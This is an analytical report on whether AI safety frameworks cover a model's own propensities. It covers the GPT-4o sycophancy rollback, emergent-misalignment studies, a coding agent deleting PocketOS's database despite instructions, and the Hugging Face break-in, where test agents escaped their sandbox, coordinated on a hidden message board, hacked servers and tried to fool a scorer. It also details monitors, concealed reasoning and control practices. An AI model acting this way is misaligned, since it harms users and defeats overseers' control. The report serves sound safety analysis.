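OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities could not have caught the problem, because the update changed what the model tended to do. The user trial was not much better suited to catching it, because it relied partly on the kind of approval ratings used in the new reward signal. A model trained to please was therefore likely to do well in the trial.

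A few testers were uneasy about the update, but the numbers were good and OpenAI launched it, a decision it later called a mistake. The rollout ran from Thursday 24 April to Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI said that in those few days the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it had supported outright delusions and destructive ideas. Nobody has published a count of people harmed, but OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. With that many users, even a very low propensity can do a great deal of harm. If a tendency seriously harmed one in 100,000 of them, it would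 harm 5,000 people, which is on the scale of OpenAI's severity line.

Sycophancy was also measurable. OpenAI was already researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but hadn't made that work part of its launch approval process. After the rollback, the company began adding sycophancy tests to that process. It also promised to block launches over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even when it can't measure them perfectly and user trials look good. It had previously used its hallucination and deception tests mostly to track progress.

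This is a commitment about propensities, and in one respect it goes further than the framework, which tracks a risk only if a capability test can measure it. But it has no pass mark, and OpenAI made it in a blog post rather than in one of the published frameworks that American state laws require large developers to follow. Version 2 of the framework applies to an updated model only if the update has a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, so it would not cover a second update like this one either.

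### Emotional reliance and the lawsuits

OpenAI wrote that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had started to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it hadn't treated as a primary focus. There is still little research on how this affects people. In a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, published in March 2025, participants who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, socialise less and depend on it more. However, participants largely chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the other way round.

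Families of people who died have made much stronger claims in court. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after discussing it with ChatGPT for months. His parents allege that the chatbot validated his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and told him how to hide the evidence of an earlier attempt (Carrier Management, 2025). They also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but didn't end them, because the company put engagement first (Fortune, 2025).

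OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In a court filing described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown significant risk factors for years before he used it.

The sycophantic update can't have contributed to Raine's death, since he died two weeks before its release. His parents blame GPT-4o from before the update, and the rollback returned users to an earlier version of that model.

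Plaintiffs in another suit allege that GPT-4o intensified a man's delusions before a murder-suicide, according to Benesch's *AI Reporter* (2026). Reuters' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter’s suicide* (2026) reports that OpenAI faced 18 similar suits in California when Kristie Carrier, a Canadian, sued it in June 2026 over her daughter's suicide. Carrier alleges that her daughter told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts more than a dozen times and that OpenAI's systems never passed the conversations to a human.

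These are allegations, and lawyers choose which cases to bring, so even a long list of complaints doesn't show how often the model responds badly to people at risk. OpenAI's figure of more than 100 referrals doesn't show it either, because a chatbot could recommend a crisis line 100 times and still do serious harm in another conversation. Measuring the propensity would require examining a representative sample of conversations with vulnerable users, including long ones, and only OpenAI has those conversations.

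### Bad habits that spread

GPT-4o became sycophantic by accident. *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) showed how far the effects of a small amount of deliberately bad training can spread. Betley and colleagues trained the finished GPT-4o model further, a process called fine-tuning, on a narrow set of 6,000 coding tasks with answers that contained security flaws.

The fine-tuned model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, whereas the original model gave none, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the version published in *Nature*. When asked for philosophical thoughts, for example, the fine-tuned model suggested that AI should enslave humans. It suggested that a user who had had enough of her husband have him killed. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns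 that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours* (2026) quotes a commentator who puts the rate of harmful answers at up to about 50% for some newer models.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the 20% rate comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. On the 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

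Results from later studies differ on how easily the effect appears in smaller models. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on 12 open models. They compared each one with a copy trained on secure code, since any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. Only two models showed the effect in both of their training runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers researchers count to measure a model's size.

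Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on wrong advice in several subjects. Every set of wrong advice caused more misalignment than insecure code did, and subtly wrong answers caused slightly more than absurd ones. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, trained small open models on some of the same data, and all of them became misaligned.

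| Study | Models | Training data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betley and colleagues | GPT-4o | Insecure code | Harmful answers to 20% of selected questions, 6% of questions fixed in advance |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | 12 open models, up to 671 billion parameters | Insecure code | Consistent effect in two models |
| Paulo and colleagues | Open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters | Wrong advice on careers, cars or education | Effect in every model, with about 45% harmful answers from one 7-billion model after wrong career advice |
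| *Activation Oracles* | Two open models of 8 and 9 billion parameters | Bad advice on money, sport or health, mixed half and half with ordinary chat | 18% in one of six combinations, negligible in the rest |

The last row, from *Activation Oracles* (2025), suggests a cheap precaution, since the ordinary chat seems to have suppressed the effect.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) offers a less alarming explanation than a hidden evil character. The fine-tuned model's answers tended to be more harmful when the question was closer to the training examples in the original model's internal representations. The average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73. When the researchers kept the content of the training examples but rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. The harmfulness scores came from another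 language model and correlated only moderately with human scores (about 0.6), so small differences between these studies mean little.

The test questions used by Paulo and colleagues fit this explanation. Many of them ask for practical help, such as how to put out a pan of burning oil. If a model that learned to give bad career advice then gives bad advice about burning oil, it has carried a habit into a new subject and needn't have acquired hostile aims. Harmful answers were more common on the safety questions. But a wrong answer is just as dangerous to someone with a kitchen fire whether or not the model has hostile aims, and giving one takes hardly any ability.

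None of these studies reports harm to anyone, because the models stayed in the laboratory. The practical risk comes from the many companies that adapt a model to their own business, since a little bad data can be enough to misalign it. When Paulo and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on a random 5% of the career advice, roughly 300 examples, it became about as misaligned as it did with all 5,900.

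A footnote to OpenAI's framework sets a rule for the company's own fine-tuned models. If the original model was below the High threshold, a fine-tuned version ordinarily needs no further safety measures unless there is reason to think its capabilities have increased significantly. Emergent misalignment changes a model's behaviour without such an increase, so the rule gives OpenAI no reason to check for it.

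Schreiber and Goldstein found that developers can often avoid misalignment by stopping training early. In five of the seven training runs where misalignment appeared, the model had learned at least 90% of the intended task beforehand. But a developer knows when to stop only if it tests for misalignment during training, which means running a propensity test on a model that may be far below every capability threshold.

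### A database deleted in nine seconds

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, much as the online shop's agent might delete the orders. PocketOS was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. The agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when it found that its login details didn't match, and it deleted the database while trying to fix the problem by itself. The founder said the agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them (Chandler, 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*).

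The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public register of AI incidents. The agent wasn't the only cause. Tom's Hardware (2026) attributes the loss of the backups to how the cloud provider, Railway, had built its system. Accounts of the final damage differ. The founder described months of lost customer data, but ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) says that Railway's chief executive helped restore the data after the founder's post spread online.

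Opus 4.6 was a flagship model, so it wasn't exempted for being weak. Precautions against weapons or large cyberattacks don't stop an agent from deleting its user's database. The loss seriously harmed one small company and its customers, but it was negligible by any framework's standards.

The PocketOS incident alone can't establish a propensity, because nobody knows how many similar jobs the same agent finished without trouble. The agent may also have misidentified the database it was deleting. A rule that agents must ask before any irreversible deletion, backed by permissions that enforce it, would have helped PocketOS whether the cause was a propensity or a mistake.

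### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

A risk can be dropped from a framework without getting any smaller, as happened with persuasion. The first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, treated persuasion as one of its four areas of risk. OpenAI removed it from version 2, saying that persuasion didn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm and that many of its problems needed society-wide solutions. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would instead rely on its rules for how models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying with its tools, and investigations of misuse.

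The first reason is consistent with the framework. A manipulated election could do enormous damage, but few people would measure that damage in deaths, and it would be hard to attribute hundreds of billions of dollars in losses to the manipulation. But the removal left OpenAI without a published level of persuasive ability at which it would have to act.

Evidence about that ability has since become much stronger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with either an AI model or a human trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The human persuaders competed for cash prizes of up to £1,000, except for the ordinary members of the public, who could earn a £10 bonus.

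| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after about eight hours of coaching with the AI | 4.1 |

The AI's main advantage seems to be volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was. Inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones, and participants were largely unable to tell them apart.

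In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. It was still larger than the human effect, which was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared. The participants were also paid volunteers who talked to a stranger for about 15 minutes, and a real campaign would struggle to get that much attention.

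The researchers told the models to persuade, so these experiments measured a capability, not how often a model manipulates people on its own initiative. They do show that testers can measure persuasion well by comparing models with skilled humans, so difficulty of measurement is a poor reason to leave persuasion out. Severity is still a defensible reason, because the experiments don't come close to establishing harm on the scale of thousands of deaths, and OpenAI's definition excludes lesser harms to a society.

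OpenAI returned to persuasion in May 2026 in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to satisfy regulators. The framework covers "harmful manipulation", including influence operations and election interference. This is one of the four risks that the EU Code makes compulsory to cover, though OpenAI calls its approach exploratory.

Andrew Maynard's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (Future of Being Human, July 2026) uses this history to explain how companies choose which risks their frameworks cover. He compared documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026, some voluntarily and some to comply with the law. He identifies four filters that a risk has to pass to stay in a company's own framework: measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost. A risk that fails becomes an "orphan risk", one that still matters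 but that no framework covers. Maynard calls the gap between the risks a company selects and those regulators select for it the "safety differential".

OpenAI lists measurability and severity among its criteria, which directly supports Maynard's first two filters. Competitive cost is harder to establish from published documents, since a company is unlikely to write that it dropped a risk because managing it would be expensive. But the return of persuasion to the list fits his account. He finds little sign that the danger had suddenly grown by May 2026, and the obvious change was that regulators had begun to influence the list.

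### Does other law cover the rest?

OpenAI set its severity line high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and it says its other safety work deals with many lesser harms. Thresholds in general can be defended in the same way. Rules against reactor meltdowns don't need to cover a faulty kettle in the power station's canteen, because ordinary law does. Three bodies of law could similarly cover the lesser harms from AI models.

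Companion chatbot laws come closest to regulating a propensity directly. California's SB 243, enacted in October 2025, applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. Operators must maintain a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide and referring at-risk users to crisis services. They must also remind known minors at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue, and the law sets no capability threshold or minimum number of deaths.

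It is also narrow. It requires a procedure but sets no limit on how often the chatbot may fail. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance, so it wouldn't have helped PocketOS. Much of what went wrong with GPT-4o in April 2025, such as praising a reckless plan, had nothing to do with suicide.

Product liability covers more harms than the thresholds do, since one death is enough for a claim. The Raine family's claims include wrongful death, negligence and strict products liability, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Under strict liability, a plaintiff has to show that a defect in the product caused the injury, but not that the company was careless. If the families win, companies will have a strong financial reason to test how their models treat vulnerable users.

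But a lawsuit begins after the injury, and the plaintiff has to prove what caused it, which OpenAI disputes in the Raine case. Product liability also mostly concerns injuries to people and damage to property. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly includes software and covers the destruction of data, except data used for professional purposes. A business in PocketOS's position would have to rely mainly on its contracts with its suppliers.

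Consumer protection law suits the sycophancy case best in principle. American federal law prohibits unfair practices that cause substantial injury consumers can't reasonably avoid, unless the benefits outweigh the injury. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces this law, has long held that a small harm to many people can count as substantial, which is nearly the opposite of a severity threshold set at one enormous disaster. But the Commission usually acts after it has found and investigated a practice. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update within about five days, and no consumer law had required it to test for sycophancy before release.

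The defence of thresholds is therefore sound for harms that victims notice, can trace to a model and can afford to take to court. For those harms, a frontier safety framework would add little except earlier testing, though that is valuable when the injury is a death. The defence is much weaker for small harms spread across many people. A voter who changes her mind because a chatbot told her a dozen false things has no injury that a court would recognise, and she probably doesn't know that the claims were false. Her case is no stronger if the chatbot makes such claims to millions of people, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still has no category for this harm.

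## Do safeguards against misuse restrain a model acting on its own?

Most safeguards that capability thresholds trigger exist to stop people from using a model to do harm. Some also restrain a model that does harm nobody asked for, but others have almost no effect on it.

### The attacker in the threat model

A threat model describes who might cause a harm, how they would do it and what they would need. The early frameworks focused on biological weapons and cyberattacks. Many of the people who want to carry out such attacks lack the skill. A model that supplies the skill adds to the danger whatever its own tendencies are, so a developer can leave those tendencies out of the threat model. Companies also began writing frameworks when chatbots mostly produced text, and a person had to act on that text to release a virus or break into a server.

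The clearest official example of this approach is the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines also known as NIST AI 800-1. It covers the risk of deliberate misuse, for example to develop weapons, attack computer systems or generate child sexual abuse material, and excludes accidental harm in a footnote.

A developer that follows the draft writes a list of "threat profiles" before training a model. Each profile lists the people who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks they would have to complete, the tasks the model could help with, and the resulting harm. The developer then estimates the risk, partly from how many such people there are and what motives and resources they have. The developer can fill in every part of the profile for a gang that wants to extort money from hospitals, but has nobody to list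 as a misuser if a coding agent deletes an online shop's orders while repairing a web page.

The draft also tells developers to consider only the marginal risk, meaning what the model adds to the tools that attackers already have. This makes sense when the concern is a terrorist who could otherwise use a search engine, but it helps little with an agent that deletes the shop's orders on its own, because nobody was otherwise planning to delete them.

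The draft's definition covers more models than guidance on misuse requires, including models that could evade human control through deception. A developer following the guidelines would ask who might misuse this ability, but nothing in a threat profile would prompt the developer to ask whether the model might use it unasked. The U.S. AI Safety Institute acknowledges that the draft doesn't address every important risk and refers developers to other guidance for the rest.

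NIST does not appear to have published a final version of the draft or withdrawn it. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the institute released a first version in July 2024, received comments from more than 70 experts, and published the second version in January 2025. The second comment period closed on 15 March 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* records no step after the processing of those comments.

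### What each safeguard assumes

Suppose the shop's agent runs on a model that has crossed a cybersecurity threshold, so it comes with the usual safeguards against misuse. The owner asks it to repair an update that failed halfway. The agent lacks a permission it needs, so it breaks into the administrator's account and then deletes the orders. The owner's request was innocent, and the agent itself chose a harmful way to carry it out.

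| Safeguard | Assumed source of harm | Effect when no user asks for harm | Effect inside the company | When testers switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | A user who asks for dangerous help | Uncertain, because there is no harmful request to refuse | The same, but weaker if staff use a version that refuses less | The model may carry out harmful steps it would normally refuse |
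| Input classifiers | A user who asks for dangerous help | Almost none | Almost none | Little changes for an innocent request |
| Output classifiers | A user who is about to receive dangerous content | Can catch recognisable attack code, but not an ordinary command used without permission | The same, if the company applies them to internal use | Attack code passes |
| Identity checks and tiered access | An untrustworthy user | Reduce how often the least restricted model runs, but don't restrain it | Little, since many employees need access | Little changes, because testers already have permission |
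| Account bans | A user who keeps trying | Can stop one customer's agent after the event | Little | Little changes |
| Protection of model weights | A thief or a disloyal employee | Helps if the model tries to copy itself out, but not if it misuses access it already has | The same, and especially important because the weights are there | The model could copy itself more easily |
| Monitoring | A malicious user or the model, depending on what it checks | Works if it compares actions with what the user authorised, and acts in time | The same, if it covers internal use | In observation-only mode, it records the harm but doesn't stop it |

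**Refusal training** might also restrain a model acting on its own to some extent. A model that has learned not to help people break into accounts may be less inclined to break into them for its own purposes. But a model's refusal rate is a poor guide to how it will act on its own. Astra refuses harmful cyber requests far more often than its predecessor, Sol. It attempted more unauthorised attacks than Sol in the UK AI Security Institute's simulation, but fewer in OpenAI's honeypot test. A company's own security researchers may also need a version that refuses very little, and that version loses whatever restraint came with the refusals.

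Classifiers that screen inputs are of little use in the shop example, because the request to repair an update is harmless. An output classifier is more likely to catch the break-in, because code for breaking into an account looks much the same whether a user or the model initiated it. But it will probably allow the deletion, because programmers delete data all the time and this command was harmful only because the owner hadn't authorised it.

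**Identity checks and tiered access** let a company give its least restricted model only to people it trusts. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the standard release of Astra won't write even demonstration attacks, while vetted testers get fuller access. Vetting confirms that the customer is a security professional, but it doesn't test what the agent will do during a long job. Tiered access still helps because the unrestricted model does fewer jobs. If that model attacked a stranger in one job out of 100,000, reducing its jobs from ten million to 200,000 would cut the expected number of attacks from 100 to two. The same reduction in jobs would have this effect however the company chose the users.

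**Account bans** make even less sense here. Banning the shop would punish the victim and leave the same model running for everyone else. A better equivalent for agents is to stop the run that went wrong and pause similar ones, as American agencies recommended in October 2026.

**Protection of model weights** works better because limits on large outgoing transfers apply whether a person or a model is sending the data. The NIST draft recommends such limits and discusses insider threats, but the insider in its example is a person who develops or deploys the model. A developer thinking only of such people might restrict which employees can access the weights but overlook what its AI agents can access with an employee's login. Protecting the weights also doesn't prevent the damage an agent can do without copying itself.

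**Monitoring** depends most on what the developer built it to find. A monitor for misuse looks for dangerous requests and suspicious patterns in an account. To catch the shop's agent, a monitor has to check whether the owner's request covered what the agent did. It must also act quickly. The agent at PocketOS deleted the company's database in nine seconds. Participants in a NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

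Monitors of this kind also rely on the model's own written reasoning. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. The LessWrong post *GPT-6 Astra* calls fewer attempts at misbehaviour combined with better concealment "exactly the scary combination". That is a fair worry, although most of OpenAI's evidence comes from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides its reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. A monitor that also checks the agent's commands doesn't depend entirely on its written reasoning.

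### OpenAI's two pathways

OpenAI drew the same distinction when it designated Astra as Critical on 1 September 2026. It wrote that it had to cover two pathways to severe cyber harm: malicious people using the model, and the model "taking unauthorized, misaligned actions" without a malicious user. It noted that the second pathway exists during internal development as well as after release. OpenAI's framework already provided for both pathways, and Appendix C.2 covered the second.

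Against malicious users, OpenAI combined several layers:

- It trained Astra to refuse more reliably, and to refuse a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk.
- Classifiers screen for cyber abuse. Some of them, introduced with GPT-5.6, examine the model's internal activity.
- For high-risk users, monitoring takes in more context, because a person can spread an attack over several conversations.
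- A team on call around the clock investigates newly discovered ways of getting past the safeguards.
- OpenAI planned to extend access for advanced cybersecurity work from the first testers to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, refusals rose from 59% for Sol to 91.5% for Astra, so the share of requests not refused fell to about a fifth of what it had been.

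This is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and a model that fails to refuse doesn't necessarily give useful help. Even so, the calculation shows why OpenAI also needs bans and alert monitors, which limit how many attempts an attacker gets.

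The refusal rates are evidence only about the first pathway, because the tests record how Astra responds when somebody asks for forbidden help. They would give the same result no matter how often a model attacked people without being asked.

For the second pathway, OpenAI trained Astra to respect security restrictions and stay within the scope of its task. In one test, each run started just after auto-review, an automatic check on an agent's proposed actions, had rejected an action. Astra could stop, look for a safer method, try a similar command, or exploit a badly configured setting to bypass the check. OpenAI counted the last two as failures and reported that Astra never tried to get around the review. This is evidence about a propensity, which is much closer to the shop's problem than any refusal rate.

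OpenAI's internal monitoring system can interrupt an agent. OpenAI also put similar monitoring on all tool use by Astra's outside customers, which it says takes a significant amount of computing power. For internal use, it added an alignment evaluation that can block a model.

Misuse and a model acting on its own sometimes need opposite responses. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the company may ask the user to review the action before the agent continues. This is a good safeguard for the shop's owner, who can say no when she sees that the agent is about to delete her orders. It would be useless against a criminal, who would approve the attack. The company therefore has to keep the decision away from the user in cases of misuse, even though the user is often the best person to decide when the problem is the agent's own mistakes or misconduct.

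These are OpenAI's own accounts of its safeguards and test results. The company also says that monitoring can't replace good alignment as models become more capable, and that it wants future models to behave so well that they never trigger the monitors.

### How much carries over

Defenders of misuse rules can reply that many of these measures also protect against a model acting on its own. The most thorough measure is to remove the dangerous ability. The NIST draft suggests leaving sensitive biological data out of training, or using "unlearning" techniques that reduce what a model knows about a harmful subject. A model that can't design a dangerous virus can't do so for a terrorist or on its own initiative.

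Removing dangerous knowledge works best when it is specialised and few customers need it. Cybersecurity is harder because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. OpenAI wants Astra to find flaws so that defenders can fix them, so it can't remove that skill without losing a large part of the product's value. An agent needs no specialised knowledge to delete a database, and removing its ability to delete data would make it much less useful for programming.

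Some protections outside the model work equally well against a person misusing a model and a model acting on its own. The draft recommends that developers work with scientists to improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. A supplier that refuses to make a dangerous sequence stops the order whether a person or an AI agent placed it. Fixing software flaws also protects against both. Astra found two previously unknown flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, and OpenAI was reporting them to the maintainers. Once the maintainers have fixed the flaws and users have installed the update, no attacker, human or AI, can use them.

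The reply is also right about output classifiers and monitoring, as long as the harm looks like an attack. Based on later tests, OpenAI says the safeguards in its products at the time would have prevented its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July. This is plausible, because cyber safeguards are supposed to recognise activity like breaking into a company's servers. But the claim comes only from OpenAI and covers one incident.

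Safeguards against misuse generally also restrain a model acting on its own if they act on the model's ability, its actions or the thing it might damage, but mostly don't if they act on the request or the user. Refusal training falls somewhere in between, because nobody knows how far a model's refusals to do things for others generalise to what it does on its own.

### When the safeguards are off

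Even a misuse safeguard that also restrains a model acting on its own works only while it is switched on, and testers often switch safeguards off to measure the most a model can do. The NIST draft, for example, suggests testing the model without them. Capability rules therefore cause some of the most capable models to run without some of their protections.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute gave AI agents a cybersecurity exercise, deliberately allowed them to use the internet, and disabled some of the providers' safeguards to bring out their full abilities. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, reports that agents took 19 unauthorised actions in the real world across 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators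 found no resulting harm. The article rightly warns against reading 10 in 122 as a failure rate for ordinary products. But nobody had asked the agents to take these actions, and checking the testers' identities would not have prevented any of them.

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, addressed this situation directly in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. "Super intelligence" here means AI. NIST's *Super intelligence* explains that NIST is adopting the term because an executive order of 29 September required it to.

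The agencies define a "control incident" as an agent taking significant "uninstructed" actions that break task or oversight limits. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it, so the agencies count an action as instructed if the agent was following commands that an attacker hid in a web page. They distinguish control incidents from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system is the target. In a control incident, the AI system is the source of the harm, which needn't involve hacking and can be, for example, an unauthorised payment.

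The practices are voluntary and mainly concern training and evaluation. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA as saying that they particularly concern unreleased agents "with reduced safeguards". The recommended controls therefore have to work without refusals or cyber classifiers:

- **Access.** Give agents only the access they need, and limit their network connections to an approved list where possible.
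- **Communication.** Restrict agents to the intended channels, so that they can't coordinate without permission.
- **Instructions.** Tell agents clearly what the task covers and what they must not do.
- **Copying.** Pay particular attention to any route by which an agent could copy a model's weights or run a model unmonitored.
- **Shutdown.** Build a way to block or stop agents quickly.

National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes the monitoring practices. Developers should keep agents away from the monitors and their logs, and set hidden alarms, called "canaries", that go off if an agent leaves its permitted area. They should also assume that a model's output may contain an attack on the monitor reading it.

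Most of these controls restrict affordances. None requires the developer to know how often a model misbehaves, because the agencies tell developers to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". The agencies assume that a model is prone to misbehave, much as misuse rules are designed for a malicious user. This approach is sound in a laboratory, where the developer controls the network, but harder to apply to a product whose customers want it to read their email, spend their money and change their databases.

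NIST may eventually cover the two subjects together. MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to update its main guide to incident response. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and another might cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

The October practices still define their audience by capability. NIST, NSA and CISA wrote them primarily for organisations that train or evaluate "highly capable" agents on long tasks with little human supervision, and say that they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. An online shop with a weak coding agent is outside that audience, even though the first control on the list, limited access, would have protected its orders.

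## What did the Hugging Face break-in show about capability thresholds?

In July 2026, three months before the American agencies published those practices, OpenAI was running a routine test of how well its models could hack. Some of the AI agents taking the test broke into the servers of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, though nobody had asked them to. Such tests help OpenAI decide which safeguards a model needs, and the company had turned some safeguards off so the scores would reflect the models' full ability.

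Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August: OpenAI's technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. The three spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work.

### From a note to a break-in

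In the test, ExploitGym, an agent is given software with a known flaw and must use that flaw to obtain a hidden flag. Some of the problems are impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, and these made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed during the incident.

About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. It was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran the other 5%. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. But they could all install software from a shared internal service, and some discovered they could leave notes for one another there.

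| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, one left a note asking other agents for a missing file | Nobody reacted |
| 26 May | Others used the shared service to reach the internet | Around this time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator access to the service | A security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
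| 4–7 July | Their heavy use crashed the service | Staff found the administrator access, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests |
| 8–13 July | They built a new message board, got back onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI didn't notice |
| 19–20 July | They gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters | An alert led OpenAI to stop the tests and discover the link to Hugging Face |

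OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents after the restart. About 1,200 of them used the new message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. They used previously unknown flaws and login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. They ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories before the company locked them out on 13 July.

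### What the agents wanted

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their work would be scored. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that they searched Hugging Face's datasets for solutions that would let them pass the test. But according to Greenblatt (2026), within four hours the agents had developed a cheat that worked for every ExploitGym problem. They had read the paper that describes the test, and they believed that an automated scorer would check whether they had obtained the flag through the intended flaw, so they spent days trying to fool it.

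OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. The agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks, so the attack gained them nothing. A developer who assumed that agents would stop once they had the right answer would have been wrong.

The investigation had limits. OpenAI chose the period it covered and agreed the seven questions with the investigators, and none of the questions was about how effective OpenAI's safeguards were. The investigators couldn't run the research model themselves. They had so much material that they relied on Sol to read most of it. Sol had taken part in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Their figures for messages and agents are fairly reliable, because they could trace messages back to the agents that wrote them, but their account of the agents' reasons is less certain.

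### Was the capability judged too low?

OpenAI's leaders have blamed the company's underestimation of its models. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, said the research model had gone unmonitored because the company underestimated what it could do (reported in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that the company had underestimated its models' "real-world cyber capabilities" (reported in The Next Web, *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*).

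OpenAI's post of 18 August gives a different explanation. Before the incident, the company had focused its monitoring on internal deployments of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest uses. It did not monitor every test or training run in which a model had tools, so on this account the agents went unmonitored because they were being tested.

Both accounts can be true, since OpenAI probably thought tests were less risky partly because it didn't expect a model to get out of the test environment. But they call for different remedies. If the estimate was the problem, OpenAI needs better capability tests, while if the coverage was the problem, it needs to monitor models during tests, whatever it expects them to be able to do.

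The low estimate is also only part of the explanation, because OpenAI had good evidence of the agents' abilities before the break-in, but it hadn't reached the people who needed it. By 5 July its staff knew that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders who handled this outage didn't know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant.

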